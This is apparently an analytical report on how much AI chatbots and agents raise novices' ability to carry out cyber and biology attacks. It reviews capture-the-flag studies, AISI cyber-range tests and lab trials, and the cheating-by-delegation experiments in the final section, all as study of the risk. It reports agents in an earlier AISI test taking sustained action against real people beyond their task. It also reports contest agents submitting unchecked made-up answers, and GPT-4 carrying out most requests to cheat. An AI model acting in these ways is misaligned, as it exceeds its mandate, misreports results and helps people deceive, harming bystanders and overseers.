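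| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | *a*: RAND's trial comes close | *c*: missing |
| Newer model | *b*: missing | *d*: RAND's retest comes close, but without novices |

If each letter stands for its group's success rate, the delegation effect is *c* − *a* with the older model and *d* − *b* with the newer one. The effect of the newer model is *b* − *a* for people using a chatbot and *d* − *c* for people using an agent. The difference between the two delegation effects, (*d* − *b*) − (*c* − *a*), is the interaction, which measures how much the benefit of delegation depends on the model.

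Almost nothing can be concluded from *a* and *d* alone. In each hypothetical case below, success rises from 5% with the older chatbot to 90% with the newer agent.

| Hypothetical explanation | Older chatbot | Newer chatbot | Older agent | Newer agent | Delegation effect, older model | Delegation effect, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better model did most of it | 5% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 5 points | 10 points |
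| Delegation did most of it | 5% | 10% | 80% | 90% | 75 points | 80 points |
| Success needed both | 5% | 15% | 15% | 90% | 10 points | 75 points |

If success came mostly from the better model, a beginner with a current chatbot is nearly as dangerous as one with an agent, and restricting agents would achieve little. If it required both the better model and delegation, results from older agents would badly understate the current effect of delegation.

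A fair version of this experiment would also need the same safeguards for all four groups, because otherwise a difference in refusals could look like an effect of delegation. A fifth group without AI would give the baseline for uplift. The researchers would also have to fix the exact model versions, which the *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend because companies can update a model in the middle of a study. Companies also retire old models, so the older half of the experiment may become impossible to run.

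Such a trial would need many more people than RAND had. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% between two groups, at the usual 5% significance threshold, requires about 90 people in each. The guidelines set a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the number to about 150. Detecting an interaction requires even more people. At the usual threshold, testing whether the delegation effect is 20 points larger with the newer model takes about 180 people in each of the four groups, or 720 in all. Testing whether delegation helps novices 20 points more than it helps experts, the most important comparison for the skill claim, takes the same number.

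### The same models in a chat window and on their own

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison between people with chatbots and agents working alone. At a capture-the-flag competition at an American university, the researchers offered competitors a chat assistant that ran three Claude models, and tested the same models in autonomous agents on the same challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. The organisers wrote all 17 challenges for the event, so the solutions could not have been in the models' training data.

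The competition lasted 24 hours. The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, and its model use cost under $100. Its score would have placed it second among the human teams. Agents therefore beat most of the people using the same models that were available in the chat window, which suggests that something other than the model limited people's performance.

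Before the event, most participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. In practice, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with a short instruction such as "solve this". These participants had delegated the goal in the wording of their requests. But the assistant had only some tools and was not an automatic solver, so participants generally ran its suggestions themselves and pasted back the results. They typically took 23 seconds to do so and rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands. An expert who reviewed some of the chat records thought that these users had become little more than an interface between the AI and the computer.

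Stating only a goal did not work well through that interface. Participants who repeatedly submitted the same whole challenge, hoping for a better answer, succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novice users overall. People often left out information the model needed, such as error messages, which an agent that runs its own commands can read directly. This suggests that, at least in work of this kind, much of the effect of delegation comes from letting the model see and respond to the results of its actions, and that the wording of the request may matter less.

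Refusals also mainly affected people with little experience of AI, who accounted for 91% of the errors caused by safeguards. The autonomous agents did not run into the same problem. If RAND's participants were similar, a difference in refusals could explain part of the gap between the trial and the retest.

The agents' scores also show how much a harness's benefit can depend on the model. The table gives how many of the 17 challenges each combination of model and harness solved.

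| Harness | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Switching from the worst harness to the best let Haiku, the weakest model, solve two more challenges and Sonnet nine more. Improving both the model and the harness produced a far larger gain than the sum of the gains from improving each alone, which resembles the hypothetical case in which success needed both. The better harnesses planned over longer periods and let the model install tools and type commands freely, while the weaker ones confined it to a fixed set of tools.

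This study still falls short of the four-group experiment. Nobody randomly assigned people to use the assistant or an agent. More than half the competitors were outside the study, so the human scoreboard doesn't represent people using that assistant. People worked in teams, while each agent had up to three attempts at every challenge. The researchers launched the agents, so the study, like RAND's retest, doesn't measure how well novices would operate one. Its human participants were mostly computing or security students, though 12 of the 41 rated themselves as having almost no expertise in these kinds of challenge.

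### Simulated company networks

Capture-the-flag challenges are short, but an intrusion into a company involves moving through many machines. To test whether agents can do this, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. The agent receives a goal and works through the network without human help, so these tests compare models under delegation and have no chatbot condition.

Tests of agents working alone do give some idea of how much the models improved between RAND's two studies. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI measured models on separate security tasks, using a simple harness and the same limit on text processed for every model. It estimated in February 2026 that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would slightly more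 than triple over the eight months between the August 2025 models that RAND's participants used and the models of April 2026. A better model would therefore probably have helped RAND's participants even in a chat window, but the trend comes from agents and can't show by how much.

The same tests soon became too easy. With the limit in force, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours.

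The ranges were harder, but agents have made rapid progress on them too.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

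The Last Ones is a small corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Both there and in Cooling Tower, AISI gave the agent a foothold inside the network, left a weakness for it to find and provided no defence. With ten runs each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance.

Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December, is a more demanding test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network that represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI spent five months building the test and expected it to remain difficult for some time, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an account by the news site Thesis9. Both Astra models solved it in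 every completed run. With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, but the result was not a single lucky run.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agents were given only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI found that the models did original security research to get there. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, an attacker with $1,000 could afford five attempts.

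GPT-5.6 Sol's failure helps interpret the two-by-two experiment because it shows that delegation alone was not enough. Given the same goal on the same network, a newer model succeeded completely where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed completely. AISI noted, however, that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

For the skill claim, Zero Energy extends RAND's result from individual challenges to a whole network with good defences. An agent planned and carried out the attack, including work that would normally require a researcher. But experts had written its objective precisely, and Zorz reports that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A novice might state a vaguer goal, or not know which part of a network was worth controlling.

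Several features of the test made the task easier than a real intrusion. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions the public can use. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, which was roughly equivalent to starting with a foothold. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud systems and no real users. Its small size probably both helped and hindered the agents, since a larger network gives an attacker more to search but also more ways in.

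Other features of the test may have made it harder. The agents had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access that autumn, after agents in an earlier test used it to take sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that those actions went beyond the task, and that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had made changes. AISI also thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could have improved the results on Zero Energy.

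### Networks that fight back

The biggest difference between these tests and a real attack is that the tests had no security team. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defences. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI watched for intruders and responded to them. An agent therefore didn't have to hide its activity, as long as the automatic controls didn't stop it, and could spend 15 hours or more on trial and error. A good security team might end a real attack after an early alarm.

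The security company Irregular tested models on separate skills as well as in longer scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-6 Astra average success rates of 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% respectively for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the newer model scored 52% and the older one 51%, so getting into systems and avoiding detection appear to be different abilities.

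A rate like that would severely handicap an agent that had to avoid detection at several points. If it had three independent chances to be caught and got past each one 52% of the time, it would remain undetected in 0.52³, or about 14%, of attempts. This calculation treats a test score as a real chance of escaping notice, which it isn't, and many companies don't respond quickly to alarms. But it shows why perfect scores against a passive network may not carry over to a defended one.

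Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This is compatible with AISI's result, because the two organisations tested different systems and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

Adding defenders would make the tests more realistic but much harder to interpret. Sperisen and colleagues point out that the outcome would then depend on the defenders' skill, and that such tests cost more to build. AI also helps defenders, so a test that gives it only to the attacker can overstate the change in risk. In May, AISI said it was working on active defences for its ranges. It also plans to run Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, to distinguish breaking in from moving around afterwards.

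### Work that a person has to carry out by hand

An agent can carry out an intrusion because nearly every step happens on a computer. In laboratory work, a model can give instructions, but a person still has to handle the materials and operate the equipment. Laboratory trials therefore show how much AI helps novices who can delegate much of the planning but very little of the execution.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these trials. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks relevant to biosecurity. The researchers gave them objectives but no procedures, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers had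 the safety filters turned off, so refusals like those RAND saw are unlikely to explain the result.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five people without AI (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the 6.6% baseline, the data are compatible with completion rates from about 1.6% to 17% for people with AI. The trial rules out a very large increase, but it can't distinguish between no effect and one that a biosecurity agency would care about.

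The tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and even specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because almost everyone in both groups failed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. RAND had the same problem with its harder attack chains.

Partial progress gives more information than completion. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. On one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that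 AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

As with the "onboarding" effect in RAND's trial, people with a chatbot started more easily but then failed at a later step they had to carry out themselves. The ten-step calculation in the discussion of planning gives a reason to expect this, since one step that is still hard for a beginner limits the success of the whole chain.

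Some of the obstacles came from the models. In one task, people with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right materials, because the models frequently recommended the wrong ones. Other obstacles came from the work itself. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did no better.

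An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had results more favourable to AI, but only ten participants. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked employees with no laboratory experience to complete a three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show how participants would have done without that help.

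While preparing that pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio. It often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A software agent that makes a similar mistake usually gets an error message and can try something else. In the laboratory, the model can correct the mistake only if the person notices it and describes it properly.

Newer models may do better than those of 2025, partly because they may make fewer errors when choosing materials or analysing data. Hong and colleagues mention a specialised biology system that had already reduced such errors by the time they published. People are also becoming more practised at getting useful answers from AI. Neither change would give a novice the manual skill that lab work requires. Connecting models to automated laboratory equipment could have a larger effect, because the novice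 could then delegate some of the lab work too. Hong and colleagues didn't test such a system, and they warn against treating their estimate as a worst case for current AI.

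## Competition results and usage records on the value of expertise

In computer work, unlike laboratory work, an agent can take over nearly all of the execution. Expertise might then be less valuable, because the agent supplies the know-how, or more valuable, because somebody still has to direct the agent and notice when it goes wrong. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more from AI than technical people did, but the trial was too small to settle the matter. Usage records and hacking competitions cover far more people, but those people were not randomly assigned to use AI.

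### 400,000 sessions of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Most users therefore delegated named subtasks or defined goals, and few gave Claude a vague goal and left the rest to it.

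The model also rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, rather than in their job, on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they specify exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

Experts got more work out of each instruction. A novice's prompt typically led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference came from what people were working on. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions,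 compared with 140% before adjustment.

People can give an agent more work at a time without giving up control. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which draws on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, found that the developers planned the work, supervised it closely and kept complex tasks for themselves.

Sessions also succeeded more often when the user had more expertise. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if the model judged that the person had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. It counted sessions as having run into "trouble" if they contained errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or signs of frustration.

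| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject was enough to get most of the benefit. Being a programmer mattered less, since in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

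### How the ratings could create the result

A model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, which may inflate the link between them. It rated expertise by how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Someone who asks for tests will look more expert and will also leave more of the evidence needed for a verified success. A competent person whose session goes badly through no fault of their own may look confused.

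A modest bias of this kind could produce the whole gap. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled people each run one session and 250 succeed. The model labels 10% of the successful users as novices, but 20% of the unsuccessful ones, because failure makes them look less competent. The people labeled novices then include 25 who succeeded and 150 who failed, a success rate of 14%. Everyone else has a success rate of 27%. This is close to Anthropic's result.

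There is no evidence that the real bias is this large, and some errors would work in the opposite direction. Random mistakes in rating expertise would hide part of a true link. Experts may also complain more readily when something is wrong, and complaints count as a sign of failure. Anthropic found that its ratings matched a strong reference model's in most sessions, but two models can share a bias.

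Anthropic also couldn't see what happened to the work afterwards. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 other sessions, in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version. Anthropic left out non-interactive use as well, in which people don't steer the agent as it works. People probably delegate most fully in many of those sessions, so the value of expertise there could be quite different.

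### Measuring skill before the task

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) avoided the circularity by giving 54 computing students a quiz on web programming before they started. The researchers then randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited code directly or a chatbot that offered only general help, both using GPT-4.1. The students had 50 minutes to build a browser game.

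Chatbot users with higher quiz scores built more accurate games. Nearly all agent users did well, so their quiz scores made no detectable difference, and knowing how to code gave them little advantage.

The advantage returned when the researchers asked students about the code they had just submitted. In both groups, students with higher quiz scores understood their code better, though agent users understood theirs much less well than chatbot users did. All the students then had to extend their games with only the chatbot to help. Agent users did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. When the researchers adjusted for that, agent users did worse.

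This comes closer to measuring the delegation effect than comparing RAND's trial with its retest does, because the model stayed the same. It still exaggerates the benefit of an agent over an ordinary chatbot, because the researchers' chatbot had no access to the student's code and they had instructed it to give no more than five lines at a time. The task was also easy enough for the agent that expertise could make little difference.

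### Hack The Box's contest between people and AI-assisted teams

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training, held a contest in November 2025 that let teams enter as human-only or AI-assisted. Over 72 hours, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. In the AI-assisted teams, people supervised AI agents. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, compares the two groups at different levels of the rankings.

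| Teams compared | AI-assisted teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams | AI-assisted teams' speed, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

AI-assisted teams' advantage in challenges solved shrank towards the top of the rankings, while their advantage in speed grew. Of these two measures, Mitchell's report that elite teams gained most from AI therefore holds only for speed. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

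Accounts of the contest disagree about whether AI made weaker teams faster. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI-assisted teams were marginally slower on average, while Hack The Box's report describes them as 1.4 times as fast. IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

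The headline figure of 3.2 also depends on how Hack The Box calculated it. For each challenge, the company divided the AI-assisted teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate. It then averaged these ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human-only teams solve them 20% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, but the AI-assisted teams' overall solve rate is only 2.1 times as high. Among teams that solved at least one challenge in the real contest, the solve rate was 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of 1.7.

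The shrinking advantage at the top is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, strong teams leave little room for improvement. If human-only teams already solve 60% of the challenges, no other team can solve more than 1.67 times as many. Second, Hack The Box sorted teams by their results in the contest, not by their skill beforehand. A mediocre team with an excellent agent could have finished in the top 5%, so the table doesn't show how much AI would help an expert or a novice.

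Teams also chose whether to enter with AI, and people able to connect an agent to a competition platform may be better hackers to begin with. At Hack The Box's next large contest, the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an agent account, according to the company's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. So had 16 of the next 75 teams, but only 21 in the rest of the field. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observes that the people who least needed help were the ones who brought agents. Hack The Box agrees that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results.

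Readers have more reason to be cautious about the company's advice than about its counts. The company warns that AI gives beginners a "productivity illusion", in which they solve more without learning more, and it recommends investing in training, which it sells. Balepur and colleagues' experiment makes the warning plausible, but the contest didn't test what anyone had learned.

### Novices and experts with the same assistant

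In the university competition that Tang and colleagues studied, participants rated their own security knowledge and reported how many security challenges they had previously solved with AI. Among participants with little security knowledge, 64% of those with a lot of AI experience achieved middling or high scores, while 85% of those with little AI experience solved one challenge or none.

People who have solved many security challenges with AI have also practised security, so the measure mixes skill with AI and knowledge of security. The results therefore don't establish that the first can replace the second. The groups were also small, with only 22 of the 41 participants rating their security knowledge as low.

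The chat records suggest how knowledge helped. Experts told the assistant what they thought was going on and passed on the error messages and test results that mattered. On harder challenges, people with little security knowledge often kept pursuing an idea that couldn't work, and resubmitting the whole challenge was common among low-scoring teams. One participant with no experience instead learned by asking the assistant about each unfamiliar concept, and got the second-highest score in that group. This person struggled mainly with knowing what to ask.

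The best autonomous agent worked without this guidance, but human help still improved its result. Its developers returned to the five challenges it had failed and let a person watch and intervene. They solved two more, raising the score from 4,900 to 5,700 points, which would have been enough to win the competition.

In one of the two, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen on a machine without one. A person with relevant experience told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file it couldn't download, and later suggested it look at more of the code. The agent did the rest, so expertise mattered for only a few minutes of the job. But the developers had extra attempts at challenges they knew had gone wrong, and no novice tried to give the same help, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement required an expert.

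### A school contest in which hard problems stopped being hard

Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, a large competition for students and independent learners. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, examined six years of its results and found an abrupt change in 2026. The share of participants solving a typical hard challenge rose from 5–7% to above 18%. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years. The top 50 teams tied, having solved every challenge.

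The organisers think AI is the most likely cause, but they couldn't see who used it. They argue that the challenges were as difficult as before, and that leaked answers would have produced a late burst of solutions, whereas teams solved many hard challenges within minutes of the start. Both points are reasonable, but the results don't show whether teams used agents or chatbots, or whether the novices who improved were the ones using AI. The 50 teams tied at the top weren't necessarily equally skilled, because the contest had become too easy to rank them by score.

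Kearns and colleagues found that before 2023, 84% of returning players ranked higher, relative to the field, in their second contest than in their first. Afterwards, only 41% did. The researchers suspect that reliance on AI may have held back some players' learning. But stronger newcomers would also push returning players down the rankings, even if those players had learned as much as before.

Several participants told the organisers that their agents had found made-up answers on outside websites and submitted them without checking. Some of these participants were contesting their disqualification and hadn't known where the answers came from. A novice attacker who delegated in the same way would have no scoring system to reject a false answer.

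The student in Schachner's case study had about six years of experience in IT operations. Using an agent with models that are now old, she solved four of five challenges from the Austrian national contest. Her results didn't match the official difficulty levels. She solved the challenge labelled "hard" in four hours, but gave up on a "medium" one after ten hours and 20 attempts. A beginner's challenge took her seven hours because the agent couldn't operate one of the tools properly and she had to do part of the work by hand. Her progress seems to have depended more on where the agent failed than on how hard people find the task.

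### Why the skill gap can both narrow and widen

In interviews for *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a challenge designer described a growing gap between juniors who rely on AI and seniors who trained before it existed. That seems to contradict the picoCTF results, where novices caught up. Both can happen if expertise matters mainly when the agent gets stuck. The chance of success is then:

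P(success) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

where *a* is the chance that the agent finishes the task alone and *r* is the chance that the person can rescue it if it doesn't. Suppose novices rescue 10% of failed attempts and experts 50%. The figures below are invented.

| Task | Novice alone | Expert alone | Gap | Novice with agent | Expert with agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*a* = 90%) | 30% | 90% | 60 points | 91% | 95% | 4 points |
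| Hard (*a* = 20%) | 0% | 10% | 10 points | 28% | 60% | 32 points |

The gap nearly disappears on the easy task because the agent does almost everything. It triples on the hard task, which almost nobody could do before, because the agent gets far enough for an expert's help to matter. If a better agent raised *a* to 90% on the hard task too, experts would lead by only 4 points. The tasks where expertise helps will therefore likely keep changing as models improve, and results from 2025 models probably overstate its value for the challenges used in these contests.

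Anthropic's figures for sessions that ran into trouble come closest to measuring *r*. Of these sessions, 4% of those run by novices ended in verified success, compared with 15% of those run by experts. These figures may be biased in the same way as the rest of the study.

### From legitimate work to attacks

Coding skill should become less valuable in attacks, as it has in other work, because an agent can write a program for a criminal much as it does for an accountant, unless safeguards stop it. RAND's retest supports this, since an agent solved security challenges from simple prompts.

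The value of domain knowledge probably transfers as well, but the relevant domain may not be hacking. Someone who has worked in a hospital's finance department may never have written code, but knows which records matter and which interruptions would do harm. Agents could help that person more than they help a skilled programmer who knows nothing about hospitals. None of these studies tested this, and most contests couldn't, because the organisers choose the target and decide what it is worth.

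The ability to rescue a failing agent may matter more in an attack than in ordinary work. Claude Code's users generally have permission to be in the system, can run tests and can ask a colleague for help. An attacker works in an unfamiliar network, where a clumsy second attempt may alert defenders. The speed of elite teams could also matter more in an attack, because it leaves defenders less time to react.

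Success rates from programming and competitions may understate or overstate how much expertise matters in attacks. Partial success, which even novices reached in 77% of Claude Code sessions, may be useless in an intrusion. But the gap in verified success may matter little to an opportunist who can easily retry. If a novice's attacks succeeded 15% of the time and a more skilled attacker's 30%, the novice would need about seven attempts per success instead of three or four.

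## Experiments on cheating by people who delegate to machines

Both lack of skill and reluctance keep people from attacking computer systems. Many employees, for example, could copy their employer's customer list without AI but don't. If handing a goal to an agent makes wrongdoing feel less wrong, agents could create new attackers without teaching them any new skills.

The main evidence on cheating by people who delegate to machines comes from behavioural science. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) describe 13 experiments, grouped into four studies, in which people could earn a little extra money by cheating. Two of the studies compared giving a machine a goal with giving it explicit rules.

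### Ten die rolls

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one US cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everybody saw the same rolls, which added up to 35. An honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Earlier research found that cheating on this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program, in one of three ways, to report them. The second study had 801 participants, and those with a program could report the rolls themselves instead. The table includes only people who used the program, apart from the comparison group in the first row.

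| Who reported, and how | What the person did | Honest, first study (95% interval) | Honest, second study (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Reported each roll | 95% (90–98%) | 95% (93–99%) |
| Program with explicit rules | Entered the number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% (67–81%) | About 75% (67–84%) |
| Program with training data | Picked one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% (43–60%) | About 50% (37–58%) |
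| Program with a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12% (8–19%) | 16% (10–25%) |

Each group in the first study had 142 to 153 people. In the second study, the comparison group had 205 people, who reported for themselves, and about 100 people used each version of the program.

Explicit rules are commands, and the dial is a simple form of goal delegation. Honesty fell by about 20 percentage points when people gave commands, a drop the researchers had not expected, and by about another 60 points when they set a goal.

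Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who tells a program to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 2 has to spell out the lie. Someone who instead turns a dial towards profit leaves the program to work out which rolls to change, and can take the money without stating, even privately, that they want to cheat. In Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist who did not work on the study, calls it "well executed" and gives a similar explanation. She says that lying damages people's self-image, and that nudging someone else towards a lie may damage it less.

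### Is turning a dial the same as lying?

Only one of the dial's seven settings was honest, so a participant who set it at random would count as a cheat 86% of the time, about the rate the researchers observed. Their findings held when they measured cheating by the size of the reported rolls instead, but random settings would have inflated those too.

A follow-up by some of the same team suggests that people weren't setting the dial at random. *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 788 people who used the same kind of dial. With the original labels, 31% chose maximum profit and 11% chose full accuracy, whereas random choice would put about 14% on each. Among participants who instead saw the labels "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", 20% chose maximum cheating and 30% chose full honesty.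 On average, people took 64% of the extra money available under the original labels and 44% under the new ones.

Engelmann and colleagues also tested whether people cheat because they don't know what the dial will do. Half the participants could preview the program's reports at every setting. These participants tried more settings than the others and later predicted their payments more accurately, so they had evidently understood the preview. They still asked for as much over-reporting as the participants who had no preview.

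This changes the explanation somewhat, because people can know what the machine will do and still have it cheat, as long as nobody calls it cheating. With the original labels, participants rated high settings as more permissible and considered themselves more honest. Some may sincerely have thought that maximising profit was reasonable in a paid experiment, which is different from using a vague label as an excuse. Reported guilt was low under all the labels, and Köbis and colleagues found no clear pattern in their own measures of moral emotions. The moral-cost account is therefore inferred from how people behaved.

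People may also use moral cover when they have it without seeking it out. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more participants in the second study would choose the program when it came with the dial or the training data, but about half chose it whichever version they were offered. If the people who declined the program cheated as rarely as the comparison group, the cheating rate among everyone offered the dial was about 44%, compared with 84% among those who used it.

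### Asking in plain language

People usually instruct AI agents in sentences. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and for another person, and also reported die rolls themselves. About 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, judging by what participants later said they had wanted, but independent readers put the share at 40%. The 25% figure is about the same as for explicit rules and far below the 84–88% for the dial. There was no evidence that participants asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from a person.

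One possible reason is that the dial gave people a respectable phrase for what they wanted, whereas these participants had to find their own, as some did. Scientific American describes one who told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added that earning a bit more would not make them too sad. Another, in a later experiment on tax, wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Participants had also just watched short videos of honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest reporting, which may have made it harder to ignore what they were asking for.

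For someone typing a goal to an agent, 25% is probably a better guide than 85%, because attackers don't give instructions with a dial. The dial does show how far the wording of a request can shift behaviour.

### Agents that do as they're told

A person who wants help with something dishonest also needs a willing helper. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to the language model GPT-4 and to 975 people, who earned a bonus when their reports matched what the writer had wanted. Both nearly always carried out honest instructions. When the writer wanted full cheating, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and the human agents 42%. About half of the human agents reported honestly instead, which cost them money.

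The fourth study replaced the dice with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. GPT-4 carried out 61% of requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out 26%. People also asked machines for slightly more cheating than they asked of human agents. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human agent.

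Machine agents' greater compliance could therefore more than double the amount of cheating, even if people were no more willing to ask for it. If 10 people asked an agent to cheat fully on the die rolls, human agents would carry out about four of the requests and GPT-4 about nine.

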